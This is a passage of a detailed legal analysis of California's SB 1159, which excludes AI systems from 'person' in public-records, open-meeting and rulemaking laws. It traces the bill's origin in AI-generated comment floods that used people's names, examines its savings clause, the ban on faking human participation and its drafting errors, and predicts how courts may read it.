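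District staff had contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. At least three said they had not written to the district and knew nothing about the messages. Their denials show that somebody misused some people's names, but not how many. The claim became broader as people repeated it. A coalition of local governments told legislators that "many" of the people contacted had denied sending anything. According to a rough transcript published by CalMatters, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, the author of SB 1159, told an Assembly committee that about 20,000 of the messages were not "human being generated" and that very few human beings had taken part.

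Someone who visits a campaign's website, agrees with it and clicks a button to send an AI-drafted letter has taken part, if not very thoughtfully. We can't tell from three denials how many of the 20,000 senders did that. Planning Magazine writes more cautiously that the platform "may have helped generate" the emails. Advocates still did not know who had paid for the campaign or whose identities it had used when they asked the state's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026).

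The effect on the vote is also uncertain. The flood of emails probably mattered, but nobody has shown that the rules would have passed without it. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Cabaldon said the board had cited overwhelming public opposition as one of its reasons. The vote was 7 to 5, so two members could have reversed the result by switching sides. But board members who cited public opposition may also have disliked the fees for other reasons.

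Something similar happened at the Bay Area's air district, where the San Francisco Chronicle found residents who had never sent the comments submitted under their names. One said, "This was forged." Green (2026) reported in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the oil company had funded a group fighting the district's rules, which would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. Regulators recommended delaying the rules, and the group claimed victory. The donation doesn't show that Chevron knew of any forgery. As in 2017, it is hard to prove what a company knew when it pays for a campaign, because it can be two or three steps away from whoever fakes the names.

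### Objections in Britain, bots in Australia

Hannah and Paul George, of Kent, England, estimate that they spent hundreds of hours opposing a plan to turn a building near their home into a mosque. They then designed Objector, an AI service for people opposing planning applications. It scans an application for possible grounds of objection and ranks each as high, medium or low impact. It then writes letters to the council and speeches for the planning committee, and can make videos to influence councillors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a Guardian report in which experts warned that services like this could bring the planning system to a halt.

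Objector's users are real people who genuinely object. British councils are supposed to decide on planning grounds, so they need to answer a sound objection even if a machine found it, which mainly takes staff time. Cabaldon himself told the Assembly committee that such a service might be annoying but was no problem if it only amplified the user's own voice. Yet when the legislature set out its reasons in SB 1159, it cited British planning objections as its evidence that the threat "is not theoretical". It did not mention the air districts, where people's names had appeared on comments they never wrote.

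Australia's government cited bots to defend a much broader proposal, a freedom-of-information bill it introduced in September 2025. The bill would have banned anonymous requests, allowed application fees, let agencies refuse requests likely to take more than 40 hours, and widened the exemption for cabinet documents. Ministers said that automated requests were flooding agencies and that some might come from foreign actors. Critics answered that the government had offered little evidence of this and that a wider cabinet exemption would do nothing about bots. The opposition Coalition and the Greens both opposed the bill, which left the government without the votes it needed in the Senate.

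SB 1159 is much narrower. It doesn't impose fees on requesters, require them to prove who they are, or change which documents a government may keep secret.

### How SB 1159 became law

Cabaldon introduced the bill on 18 February 2026, the day after the Los Angeles Times published its investigation. The first version added one general section to the Government Code to cover six laws. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wanted the bill to amend each law separately, and Cabaldon agreed. He also added a no-inference clause, which bars the argument that the legislature, by excluding AI from "person" in these laws, meant to include it everywhere else.

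Amendments removed the Political Reform Act, which covers campaign finance and lobbying, from the bill's list of laws and added the Coastal Act and the law on the legislature's own records. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added two of the most important provisions, the savings clause for people who use AI themselves and the ban on faking a human being's participation.

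Nobody voted against the bill in any of the seven roll calls listed in LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The Senate passed it 38 to 0 in May and the Assembly 74 to 0 on 13 August. A week later the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 37 to 0. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September as Chapter 863 of 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The bill's supporters included dozens of cities and counties, the Sierra Club, a teachers' union, an association of nonprofits and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. Cabaldon argued publicly that special interests with "expensive bot armies" were drowning out real Californians (Office of Senator Christopher Cabaldon, *Bill to Stop AI Bots from Flooding Public Comment Moves Forward*).

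### What the law changes

The final text, on GovBuddy, amends seven laws that give people access to government:

- The California Public Records Act covers the records of state and local agencies.
- The Legislative Open Records Act covers the legislature's own records.
- The Bagley-Keene Open Meeting Act covers meetings of state bodies.
- The Ralph M. Brown Act covers meetings of city councils and other local bodies.
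- The Administrative Procedure Act covers comments on proposed state regulations, and hearings before state agencies.
- The California Environmental Quality Act covers comments on the environmental effects of proposed projects.
- The California Coastal Act covers planning along the shore.

Each of them now has a clause saying that "person" does not include "artificial intelligence systems, autonomous agents, or robots, whether physical or digital". In most, the clause also lists terms such as "interested person" and "member of the public", and in all of them it covers "any other similar terms" for those who deal with government agencies. This broader wording avoids the weakness in North Dakota's definition, which applies only to the word "person".

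Companies keep their rights under SB 1159, so an oil company can still comment on a regulation in its own name. The legislature declared that the terms cover human beings and also "legally recognized entities" that can genuinely take part in democratic government, though the Public Records Act's clause is less clear because it also excludes "other nonhuman entities". Some supporters described the law as if only human beings could use it. Deb (2026), writing for the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network, told Cabaldon that the bill clarified that these laws "apply to natural persons". The Governor of California, in *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), described a rule that comments at local government meetings must come from "real people, not AI bots", but the law applies well beyond local meetings.

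Cabaldon told senators that the exclusion clause only frees an agency from having to treat a bot as a human being, so there was "nothing to enforce" (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2026). The clause doesn't forbid anything, and a council may still read a machine's comment if it finds the comment useful.

### Using AI for yourself

The savings clause protects a natural person who uses AI to "facilitate the person's own engagement" with an agency. It mentions assistive technologies because disability advocates had pointed out that AI already helps some people take part who otherwise couldn't. The clause plainly covers the resident who has her AI agent request her city's towing contracts.

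The protection applies only if the "volume and frequency" of what she sends are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". One request easily meets this condition. But suppose she becomes curious about towing across California and has her agent send the same request to every city in the state in an afternoon. Each city receives a single ordinary request, but hardly anyone would have sent several hundred by hand. The condition doesn't specify whether to count what she sends to one agency or to all of them. It also depends on what is ordinary, which may change as more people use agents.

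Cabaldon described the bill as allowing more than its wording did. Assemblymember Carl DeMaio asked him whether somebody could still use AI to write a very cumbersome records request covering vast amounts of data, if a real individual consented to sending it. Cabaldon said yes, and added that such a request would no longer be "subject to the language of the bill". DeMaio also asked about websites where a supporter types in a few words and AI writes the letter. Cabaldon said this was entirely allowed, even if the person spent one second on it and hardly thought about it. He did not mention the condition on volume and frequency, although the committee had added it in the same amendment they were discussing.

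### Faking a human being

The ban on false representation forbids a person from knowingly using AI to make it look as if a natural person appeared before a "governmental agency", submitted information to it or otherwise engaged with it. The ban covers any such agency and is not tied to the seven laws.

This provision fits the air districts' problem much better than the exclusion clause does. Anyone who knowingly has an AI system write to a board in the name of a resident who never agreed to it breaks the rule, as does anyone who passes off a synthetic witness as human at a video meeting. But the section contains no penalty of its own, and it doesn't cover people who forge letters without AI. It would also be hard to use against a company that funded a campaign and never asked where the names came from.

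At the first hearing, in March, Senator Roger Niello asked how the bill would have dealt with the earlier floods of comments if it had already been law. Cabaldon gave examples of what an agency could do, such as declining to hear thousands of synthetic people on video, and acknowledged that written comments were more difficult. He also insisted that the bill would not affect mass campaigns in which human beings acted "at some point in that chain of command". By that test, the exclusion clause might not have covered the South Coast emails, because a human consultant ran the campaign. The best answer to Niello's question is the ban, which the Assembly added to the bill three months after the hearing.

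### Tools that may not read text

An agency may use a "disclosure verification tool" to determine whether AI is present. Another California law, the AI Transparency Act, requires the makers of large generative AI systems to offer these tools so the public can check whether content came from their own systems. The Assembly committee's description of that law mentions audio, images and video, but not text, which is the form most comments and nearly all records requests take.

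Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a coalition that campaigns on surveillance and civil rights, told the Assembly committee that detection works reasonably well on pictures but much less well on writing, citing college students falsely accused of plagiarism. Cabaldon agreed that text was harder. He suggested that some bots would identify themselves as bots if a clerk asked, and that a clerk might realize they were dealing with a bot after the twenty-seventh request. He also mentioned biometric systems that confirm that someone is human without identifying them, but he did not endorse these systems.

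Even a perfect verification tool would show only that AI had helped write the resident's request, which the savings clause allows. The clerk needs to know whether a human being wanted it sent, and can rarely tell from the text.

### Consciousness and moral agency

The legislature gave a philosophical reason for the exclusion as well as a practical one. It found that these laws assume participants who are conscious, have moral agency, can deliberate and belong to the political community, and that AI systems lack these traits "regardless of their sophistication". Justice Souter had reasoned similarly in *Rowland* when he inferred from the statute on poor litigants that it covered only human beings. The California legislature did not list any provisions that depend on these traits.

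The finding doesn't fit the laws very well. A corporation can be a "person" without being conscious, and Long Beach was one under the Public Records Act without anyone asking whether a city has moral agency. People also don't have to belong to the political community to take part. Oakland Privacy pointed out, according to the Senate floor analysis, that members of the public can comment at a council meeting without living in the area or giving their names.

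Companies and cities act through people who have all these attributes, which is a fair defense of the exclusion, but an AI agent working for the resident also acts for somebody who has them. The practical reason for the exclusion is better, and it doesn't require the legislature to know anything about machine consciousness. Software can send more requests than a small office can handle, and the resulting delays affect everybody else.

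California's constitution requires any law that changes access to local records or meetings to contain findings that it furthers public access. The legislature reasoned that SB 1159 furthers access by keeping automated systems from displacing people. That is plausible if agencies ignore only machines, but the law would reduce access if it led a city to ignore requests from real people.

### What the opponents feared

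The Assembly committee's analysis listed only two organisations against the bill, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, which defends free speech and open government. Both worried most about who would decide that a comment or request came from a machine. Oakland Privacy wrote that Californians should not have to worry that the newest answer to unwelcome speech would be "you're not human, you're an AI". The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could call a requester an AI and leave the request unanswered.

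Checking whether commenters are human could be as harmful as guessing. The Brown Act allows speakers to use an alias, and an official who tried to verify that each commenter was human might have to find out who they were. The First Amendment Coalition thought that questioning people about their use of AI would discourage them from making requests. It gave the example of a reporter or researcher who asks many agencies for the same kind of record to learn what is happening statewide. That person has a good reason to use an AI tool and is also the most likely to exceed an ordinary volume of requests.

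Cabaldon replied that the agency carries the burden of being right. He told the Assembly committee that a city would have to know a message was not human "in any way", and that a city attorney would advise being "airtight sure". Some local governments had asked him to make people confirm their submissions under penalty of perjury, but he refused because he did not want people to have to prove they were human. This was probably the most important choice he made for anonymous speakers. By the June hearing, Rosenberg said the amendments had mostly met her organisation's concerns about privacy.

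However, the text of the law does not place the burden of proof on the agency, set a standard of certainty, or provide a remedy for anyone a clerk mistakes for a bot. Senator Suzette Martinez Valladares had asked in March whether a city might violate people's First Amendment rights if its detection failed. Cabaldon agreed that this was a central question and mentioned a possible standard or safe harbour for local governments, but the final text contains neither.

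### Are the old remedies enough?

The opponents also argued that agencies already had the tools they needed, since they can ask a requester to narrow a request that is too broad or burdensome. City clerks have always had to deal with people who come in every day wanting printouts, and forged letters and bulk emails existed before AI.

Local governments answered that the potential volume of requests had changed. The Senate privacy committee estimated that a motivated person might file dozens of records requests in a year and a well-resourced group hundreds, while an AI agent could file thousands in an afternoon. Michael Silva, the vice mayor of Vacaville, described a clerk with ten days to answer each request while a journalist's request waits in the queue. Gabriela Fazio of the Sierra Club said that the air district campaigns had at least involved a consultant and a contract, but that anyone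 can now start an AI agent without hiring a firm or leaving a paper trail.

The local governments have the better argument about volume. Asking a requester to narrow a request works when one person wants too much and is willing to talk, but it doesn't help much with a thousand small requests from senders who never reply. The exclusion clause, though, will help only if the clerk can tell that no human is behind those requests. A limit on how many requests an agency must process for one requester at a time would have avoided that question, but it would also have restricted busy journalists, and someone flooding the agency could get around it by inventing more names.

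The Assembly committee observed that no agency treated AI systems as people anyway, and wrote that it was "not entirely clear what effect this bill will have". An agency that had been ignoring obvious bots can now cite a statute. Otherwise, much of the law's practical effect will depend on whether anybody uses the ban and on what clerks do when they are unsure.

Finally, Rosenberg wanted the Public Records Act taken out of the bill because public comment is only a right to be heard, while a records request creates a right to receive something. Cabaldon never really answered this objection. A council that mistakes the resident's comment for a bot's misses one opinion among many, but if the city mistakes her records request for a bot's, she doesn't get the towing contracts and may have to phone the clerk, or go to court, to prove she is a real person.

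## The drafting problems of amending many acts at once

SB 1159 put an exclusion clause in ten places in California law. Tennessee did something similar for its whole code with a single sentence. California's method has advantages, but amending ten places left more room for error, and the drafters made several mistakes.

### One definition or ten

Cabaldon could have amended the general definition of "person" in section 17 of California's Government Code. The definition includes firms, associations, corporations and several other bodies, and it applies throughout the code unless a provision or its context requires otherwise. One added sentence would have excluded AI systems from every provision that relies on the definition, including future ones.

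That sentence would still have missed much of what Cabaldon wanted. The Environmental Quality Act and the Coastal Act are in a different code. The Public Records Act has its own definition of "person," which normally overrides a general one. A city council must let "members of the public" speak, and section 17 doesn't define that phrase. Separate amendments reach fewer laws, but a drafter can fit each one to the law it amends. For example, requests under the Legislative Open Records Act go to the legislature's rules committees, so SB 1159 lets those committees use a verification tool.

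A general definition is also riskier, because it changes duties as well as rights across hundreds of provisions that nobody has reread with AI in mind. Drafters who amend each law separately have to look at it first, which makes surprises less likely, though there was still one with a law on Cabaldon's original list.

A single definition is easier to keep consistent and up to date. SB 1159 defines "artificial intelligence" eleven times, using wording that AB 2885 added to several other statutes in 2024. If that wording proves too broad, the legislature will have to change every copy, or the same program could count as AI before a city council but not before a state board.

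The bill needed its first update before it had passed. In June 2026 the Assembly committee replaced "artificial intelligence detection tool" with "disclosure verification tool" to match a pending bill on AI transparency, but in the section on environmental review the term became "verification detection tool" instead.

### Amendment by reference

Cabaldon's first draft was a single new section covering six acts and used neither method. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wanted to avoid "an amendment by reference issue". At the March hearing, Senator María Elena Durazo, who had spent much of the previous session on the Brown Act, described the problem as changing the definitions of that act's terms without amending the act. Cabaldon agreed to amend each act and promised to prove that "human beings are capable of" doing so, according to CalMatters' transcript.

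Article IV, section 9 of the California Constitution bars the legislature from amending a statute "by reference to its title" and from amending a section "unless the section is re-enacted as amended". A bill that adds six words to section 9072 of the Government Code therefore has to print the whole section as it will read afterwards. This is why SB 1159 reprints the Legislative Open Records Act's definition of "writing", including its mention of punched cards, without changing it.

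Many American states have a similar rule. Thomas Cooley, a Michigan judge, gave the classic explanation for it in *People v. Mahaney* (1865). Legislatures had been passing amendments that inserted or struck out words in an older law without showing the result, so legislators were sometimes deceived about what they were voting for, and the public had trouble working out what the law had become.

The rule would be unworkable if taken literally, because nearly every new statute changes the effect of an older one. Cooley's court upheld a law that reorganised Detroit's police because the law was complete in itself, even though it altered earlier laws by implication. In *Hellman v. Shoulters* (1896), the Supreme Court of California similarly refused to treat every statute that affects another as an amendment of it.

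Under those cases, Cabaldon's first draft might have survived. The Brown Act had no definition of "person", so a new section defining it could pass as a new rule. The draft's effect on the Public Records Act was harder to defend, because that act did define "person" and the draft changed the definition without reprinting it. If a court had found a violation, agencies could have lost the exclusion, perhaps during a dispute with someone whose request they had ignored.

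Amending each act removed that risk. According to LegiScan's list of code sections, the final bill amends six existing sections and adds five new ones. Four of the new sections contain exclusion clauses, and the fifth contains the ban on faking a human being's participation. Anyone who reads the Brown Act will now find the exclusion there, which is the purpose of the constitutional rule.

When two bills amend the same section in the same year, each reprints the whole section, and the later version normally replaces the earlier one. Drafters can prevent this by adding text that combines both sets of changes, but only if they notice the conflict. A new section, like the one SB 1159 adds to the Brown Act, is less likely to conflict with another bill.

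Article IV, section 9 also limits each bill to one subject, which can be a bigger obstacle to amending many laws at once. In *Harbor v. Deukmejian* (1987), the Supreme Court of California considered a bill that changed about 150 sections in more than 20 codes and acts. The bill's supporters said its common subject was "fiscal affairs", but the court held this was too broad. SB 1159 should not have this problem, because all its provisions concern AI systems and people's dealings with public bodies.

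### Why the Political Reform Act dropped out

Cabaldon's original list included the Political Reform Act, California's law on campaign money and lobbying. At that stage the exclusion clause covered AI systems, autonomous agents, robots "or other nonhuman entities". Staff of the Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the act, warned in the *March 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) that the last phrase didn't fit the act's definition of "person", which consists mostly of nonhuman entities such as companies and campaign committees.

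Read literally, the new clause would have limited "person" to individuals. The act forbids any "person" to make a political contribution under a false name, so a company caught doing so could have argued that the ban no longer applied to it. The staff wrote, more mildly, that amendments were "likely needed" to avoid accidentally affecting duties under the act.

The March amendments didn't solve the problem. They changed the act's definition of "person" directly, as the bill's title on BillTrack50 (2026) shows, but kept the troublesome phrase "other nonhuman entities". Nakano (2026) repeated the warning in *Legislative Update* at the end of April. Cabaldon's 9 June amendments removed the Political Reform Act from the bill. The Assembly committee's account of that version also describes the exclusion without the phrase.

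The committee's analysis doesn't explain why the act was removed from the bill. The commission's warning is the most likely reason, though deleting the phrase would have addressed it without removing the act. The act's special amendment rules may also have contributed. Voters passed the act as an initiative in 1974, and the legislature can amend it without voter approval only if the change furthers the act's purposes, two thirds of each house agree, and the commission receives the final text in advance.

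In April the Senate floor analysis listed 21 as the number of votes SB 1159 needed, a simple majority of the 40 senators, but amending the Political Reform Act requires 27. The Senate passed the bill with 38 votes, so the discrepancy didn't affect the result. Someone may have noticed it afterwards and decided that amending the act wasn't worth the trouble.

The special rules can't have been much of an obstacle by themselves, since the governor signed three other bills on the Political Reform Act in July, according to Nakano's August update. One of them, AB 1736, fits the problem of forged opinion better than an exclusion clause does. The act already barred lobbyists and lobbying firms from faking public support and from sending officials messages in the name of a fictitious person, or of a real person without their consent. AB 1736 extends the ban to lobbyists' employers, whatever software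 they use.

### Ten versions of one clause

The Administrative Procedure Act has four chapters with separate definitions, so the seven laws needed ten exclusion clauses. All ten cover "person" and include the catch-all for similar terms, but they differ in the other terms they name.

| Law | Section | Terms named besides "person" |
|---|---|---|
| Public Records Act | 7920.520 | interested person, member of the public |
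| Legislative Open Records Act | 9072 | none |
| Bagley-Keene Open Meeting Act | 11121.5 | interested person, participant, member of the public |
| Administrative Procedure Act, regulations | 11342.575 | interested person, member of the public |
| Administrative Procedure Act, Office of Administrative Hearings | 11370.1.5 | none |
| Administrative Procedure Act, general rules for hearings | 11405.70 | interested person, participant, member of the public |
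| Administrative Procedure Act, formal hearings | 11500 | participant |
| Brown Act | 54951.5 | interested person, participant, member of the public |
| Environmental Quality Act | 21066 | interested person, member of the public |
| Coastal Act | 30111 | none |

Some of the variation follows the wording of the laws being amended. "Interested person" belongs in the chapter on regulations because that chapter gives interested persons the right to comment. But the Coastal Act provides for "the public" to have every opportunity to take part in local planning, and its clause lists only "person". A lawyer could argue that the legislature left the other terms out on purpose. The catch-all for similar terms should defeat that argument, so the differences are probably harmless.

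Other oddities in the text are more serious. The copy comes from GovBuddy, a third party, so a litigant should check the official version before relying on any of them.

### Wording that could change a result

One of the ten exclusion clauses still contains the phrase that alarmed the Fair Political Practices Commission's staff. The Public Records Act now excludes "other nonhuman entities, whether physical or digital" from "person", in the same section that includes corporations. A city that wanted to turn away the records-search company could argue that a corporation is a nonhuman entity and is therefore excluded.

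The city would probably lose. Its reading would cancel most of the definition a few lines earlier, and the phrase comes at the end of a list of machines, so a judge would naturally take it to mean other things of that kind. The official summary at the head of the bill also describes the exclusion without the phrase, which suggests somebody forgot to delete it.

The phrase is more dangerous for a city than for a company. The definition lists corporations but not cities, and Long Beach qualified in 2007 only because the list was open. A school district today could argue that a city is a nonhuman entity and that nothing on the list protects it. It could add that the legislature dropped the phrase from the other laws but kept it in this one, which usually suggests that the difference was deliberate. I expect a city would win this dispute too, but it would have to argue from context, while a company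 could point out that the definition lists corporations.

The savings clause has a different gap, because it protects only "a natural person" who uses AI to deal with an agency. Newspapers, unions and research groups often file requests in their own names, and the First Amendment Coalition had warned that such requesters might want to use AI tools. SB 1159 doesn't forbid this, but an unfriendly agency could argue that if human beings needed a savings clause, organisations without one must have lost some right to use AI. The drafters could have avoided this problem by protecting any "person" whom the act already covers.

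The savings clause also begins oddly, by providing that "this section does not prohibit" people from using AI at an ordinary volume and frequency, when none of the ten sections prohibits anything. It is therefore unclear what happens to somebody who exceeds the ordinary volume. Perhaps nothing happens, or perhaps the agency may treat the requests as the machine's own and ignore them. A positive rule would have been clearer, such as one providing that a request made by a human being with the help of AI is that human being's request.

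The only real prohibition in SB 1159, section 8319, forbids using AI to fake a human being's participation. The savings clauses don't cover it, because each applies only to its own section. Suppose a man who has lost his voice uses a lifelike AI avatar to deliver his comment at a council's video meeting. The savings clause in the Brown Act seems designed for people like him, but an opponent could still accuse him under section 8319 of using AI to make it look as if a natural person had "appeared". He could answer that he was taking part and that nothing about the comment was false. He should win, but he wouldn't have to make that argument if the savings clause also referred to section 8319.

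SB 1159 defines "artificial intelligence" but not "autonomous agents" or "robots". A system counts as AI only if it can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". A script that sends the same letter under each of 500 names from a spreadsheet doesn't obviously infer anything. This hardly matters to the exclusion clauses, since nobody would call the script a person, and "robots" may cover it anyway.

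Whether a tool counts as AI matters more under section 8319, which mentions only AI. Someone who forged comments with simple software, as the college student did in 2017, could admit the forgery but deny that the software was AI. The legislature could have closed this gap by forbidding the false representation whatever the tool, as AB 1736 does.

### Slips that should do no harm

Several other mistakes look bad but are unlikely to affect anyone:

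- In section 11500, on formal hearings, the savings clause appears twice. One copy is in the list of definitions, where most of the other sections define "assistive technology". The missing definition shouldn't matter, because the clause protects the use of AI in general and mentions assistive technologies only as an example.
- The "verification detection tool" in the Environmental Quality Act has the wrong name, but the clause identifies it by criteria in another statute, and those are the same as in the other sections.
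- The clause in the Bagley-Keene Act applies to terms "as used in this article" but goes on to describe people who engage with agencies "under this chapter", which is a larger unit. The opening words determine where the clause applies.
- Section 13 of the bill, which contains the findings on public access, refers to "Section 9 of this act, which adds Section 54951.5", but section 10 adds it. The Assembly had inserted section 8319 near the start of the bill, which moved the later sections down by one, and apparently nobody corrected the reference. Since the code number is right, no reader could mistake which provision the legislature meant.

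One cross-reference is correct now but may cause trouble later. All ten clauses identify the verification tool by the criteria in section 22757.2 of the Business and Professions Code. In *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948), the Supreme Court of California held that a reference to a specific provision normally adopts it as it stood when the reference was enacted. If the legislature amends the criteria in 2028, an agency may have to argue about which version applies. Drafters can prevent this by adding words such as "as that section may be amended".

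### What the no-inference clause blocks

Suppose someone wants an AI system to count as a "person" under a California tax law that doesn't mention AI. Their lawyer could argue that legislators don't add unnecessary words, so if they excluded AI from "person" in seven other laws, they must have thought the word would otherwise include it. Since the tax law has no such exclusion, the lawyer would conclude that "person" includes AI in that law.

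Lawyers call this reasoning *expressio unius*, after the Latin maxim that mentioning one thing excludes others. It would be a weak argument here, because legislatures often spell out what they think the law already is, and the legislature described SB 1159 as a clarification. Still, the argument is easier to make when a legislature amends a handful of laws than when it adopts a code-wide definition.

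The Senate Judiciary Committee therefore had Cabaldon add the no-inference clause, which rules this argument out. The Senate privacy committee said the aim was to avoid "any misinterpretation".

The no-inference clause is already useful within SB 1159. Section 8319 begins "A person shall not", but it is outside the seven laws and has no exclusion clause. Without the no-inference clause, a company accused of faking comments could argue that its AI agent was the "person" who broke the ban, pointing out that the same bill excluded AI systems in ten other places.

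However, the clause only stops a court from inferring that an AI system is a person under the tax law. A judge could still infer the opposite by citing the legislature's finding that AI systems lack "essential attributes of personhood". The clause therefore favours exclusion without requiring it. If Cabaldon had wanted SB 1159 to have no influence on other laws, he would have needed a clause that blocked both inferences.

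The clause also doesn't apply to differences within the seven laws. The school district could still base an argument on the stray phrase in the Public Records Act, and a lawyer could still ask why "participant" is missing from the chapter on regulations.

The no-inference clause is also hard to find because it is in section 1 of the bill, which doesn't become part of any code. It is still law, but somebody who looks up the tax statute will not see it unless a publisher has added a note. If the legislature later excludes AI from "person" in an eighth law, the same argument will arise, and that bill will need its own no-inference clause.

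### How to draft it more safely

Official drafting manuals offer remedies for most of these problems. The Uniform Law Commission advises drafters to keep substantive rules out of definitions. SB 1159 mixes the two throughout, which may be how a savings clause ended up in the list of definitions in section 11500. In its *Manual on Drafting Style* (1995), the US House of Representatives' drafting office tells drafters to keep using the right word once they have found it, even if the repetition would be considered poor style elsewhere. If SB 1159 had followed that advice, the ten lists of terms would have been easier to compare and check.

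A safer bill could have combined the two techniques. One new section of the Government Code would define "artificial intelligence", state when a request made with its help belongs to the user, and allow agencies to use verification tools. Each of the ten existing clauses would then need only a sentence excluding AI, "as defined in" that section, from the terms used in that law. The bill would still print every amended section in full, as the constitution requires, but the legislature would maintain only one definition. However, a city clerk reading the Brown Act would have to look up a second section.

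The legislature can still fix some of these problems. Each year it passes a code maintenance bill, which corrects errors without changing the law. That bill could remove the misplaced savings clause from section 11500 and correct the verification tool's name. Deleting "other nonhuman entities" from the Public Records Act probably needs a separate bill, because it might change who can request records.

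## How courts may read the new definitions from 2027

SB 1159 takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no court has interpreted it yet. The first disputes will probably be minor, over a request a clerk ignored or a comment an agency left out. Judges will start from the text and ask the questions the Supreme Court asked in *Rowland* and *Return Mail*.

### One request to each of 58 counties

Suppose a reporter wants to compare towing contracts across California. Her AI agent emails one request, under her name, to each of the state's 58 counties within an hour. One county refuses to answer because nobody ordinarily sends 58 requests in an hour.

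In the text on GovBuddy, the savings clause in the Public Records Act protects a natural person who uses AI for "the person's own engagement with a governmental agency", provided the "volume and frequency of the engagement" are reasonably consistent with ordinary human participation. The county could cite the legislature's finding that AI systems work "at scales and speeds that far exceed human capacity". It could add that legislators knew about cases like this one. The First Amendment Coalition had warned the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection about researchers who file requests with many agencies, and the committee added the condition on volume without exempting such researchers.

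The reporter can answer that "the engagement" refers back to engagement with "a governmental agency", and this county received one request. The county might cite the Government Code's general rule that the singular includes the plural, so "a governmental agency" could mean all 58 counties. If both readings are possible, California's constitution favours the reporter, because an amendment that voters passed in 2004 requires courts to read a law narrowly if it limits the public's right of access to government information. The condition on volume limits access, so a court should count only the requests each county received.

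Even if the court counts all 58, the reporter can point out that reporters have long sent one letter to many offices, and that anyone with a list of addresses can do the same by email in a minute.

Two other states count a requester's requests to each office separately. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 42.56.080*, an agency may deny a "bot request" only if it is one of several from the same requester to that agency within 24 hours and the agency establishes that answering them would interfere excessively with its other essential work. Illinois relaxes its deadlines for a "recurrent requester", defined in the Illinois General Assembly's *An Act concerning government* as someone who sends the same public body at least 50 requests in a year, 15 in 30 days or seven in a week. Requests made mainly to gather news don't count. A California judge can't borrow these thresholds but can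 see from them how legislatures usually measure the burden on an office.

The reporter should win, and this is among the safer predictions about the new law. A county that refused would also risk paying her attorney's fees, because a requester who wins a public records lawsuit recovers them from the agency. The prediction would change if the agent sent all 58 requests to one county, or sent each county daily follow-ups. Even then, she could argue that she had lost only the protection of the savings clause and was still a human being asking for records.

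### A nonprofit's comment on a regulation

Before a California agency adopts a regulation, it must summarise and respond to the objections directed at its proposal, though it may group repetitive ones. Suppose a nonprofit that runs food banks has its AI agent write and file an objection to a proposed rule on refrigerators. The agency recognises the style of a chatbot and leaves the comment out of its response.

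The agency would rely on the savings clause, which protects only "a natural person" who uses AI. It would argue that the legislature mentioned "legally recognized entities" in its findings, so it could have included organisations in the clause and chose not to. On this view, a human being may comment with an AI agent's help but a nonprofit may not.

The nonprofit answers that it doesn't need the savings clause. It has a right to comment because it is itself a person under the Government Code's general definition, and the exclusion clause removes AI systems from that definition but not the organisations that use them. The agency's reading would also have the strange result that the nonprofit's director could send the same AI-written objection in her own name but the nonprofit could not. According to the Senate privacy committee's analysis, the association CalNonprofits supported the bill,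 which it is unlikely to have done if it had expected its members to lose the use of ordinary office software.

If the director read the comment and approved it, the nonprofit would almost certainly win. The case is harder if she had told the agent months earlier to object to anything that might raise costs, and nobody at the nonprofit knew about this comment. The agency could then argue that the nonprofit had not participated. But under the rules on automated contracts, a company that sets up a computer to place orders is bound by orders no employee has seen. A court would probably treat the comment the same way, but with less confidence, because those rules protect a seller who relied on the order, and nobody has relied on the comment. The director can avoid the dispute by adopting the comment in a short email before the deadline.

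Illinois's records law treats organisations differently. Since January 2026, it has defined a "person" as an individual, or an individual acting as the agent of a corporation or other body. The definition no longer includes corporations themselves. If the nonprofit's AI agent requested records in Illinois and no employee was involved, the public body could argue that no "person" had made the request.

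### A request with no identifiable user

A California city receives a request for its towing contracts from a free email account. The request is signed "Records Assistant" and names no human being or company. The city ignores it.

The city's argument is that the only requester it can see appears to be software, which SB 1159 excludes. But the Public Records Act has never required a written request or a reason for wanting the records, and a person who doesn't give a name is still a person. Senator Cabaldon told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the burden was on the local government: "If it is a human being, you must hear them" (CalMatters).

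A court is unlikely to face the question in this form, because only a person can sue, and a user who sues shows that she exists. A judge will then probably order the city to process her request. The remaining dispute would be over attorney's fees, and it could go either way. The city would say that it had no way of knowing about her, and she would say that it could have asked.

In Illinois, a public body that reasonably believes a records request was not submitted by a person has five business days to require the requester to verify, orally or in writing, that they are a person. The response deadline pauses while the body waits, and the body may deny the request if the requester does not reply within 30 days. It may not demand identifying information. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Governor Signs Bill Amending OMA and FOIA* (2025). An AI agent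 could falsely reply that it is a person, so the procedure catches only software that does not reply or that answers truthfully. It does protect a person from being denied records because a clerk wrongly guessed that the request came from software.

A California clerk can still write back, but SB 1159 doesn't pause the ten-day deadline while the city waits. A city could also put a puzzle on its web form to block software, but people may still send requests by other routes.

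Another Illinois bill, introduced by Representative Daniel Didech in January 2025, would have applied more widely. In the version published by the Illinois General Assembly (2025), an "automated request" included any request that a public body reasonably believed AI had helped to draft. A person who had used a chatbot to tidy up a letter would have had to dispute the label. The rule that took effect in 2026 is better because it depends on who submitted the request.

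Section 8 of Britain's Freedom of Information Act requires a request to state the applicant's name and an address for correspondence. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the Act, directs public bodies to its guidance on that section if they suspect that a bot is making requests without human involvement (ICO's *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence*). Using AI does not necessarily make a request invalid (Burges Salmon's *Dealing with AI-assisted FOIA requests*). A British authority can therefore reject a nameless request without deciding whether software can be a person, but the rule also excludes people who want to stay anonymous.

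If no user is behind the request, perhaps because someone abandoned an agent that kept running, California's exclusion clause applies directly. The city then does not have to answer, and a court would be unlikely to disagree.

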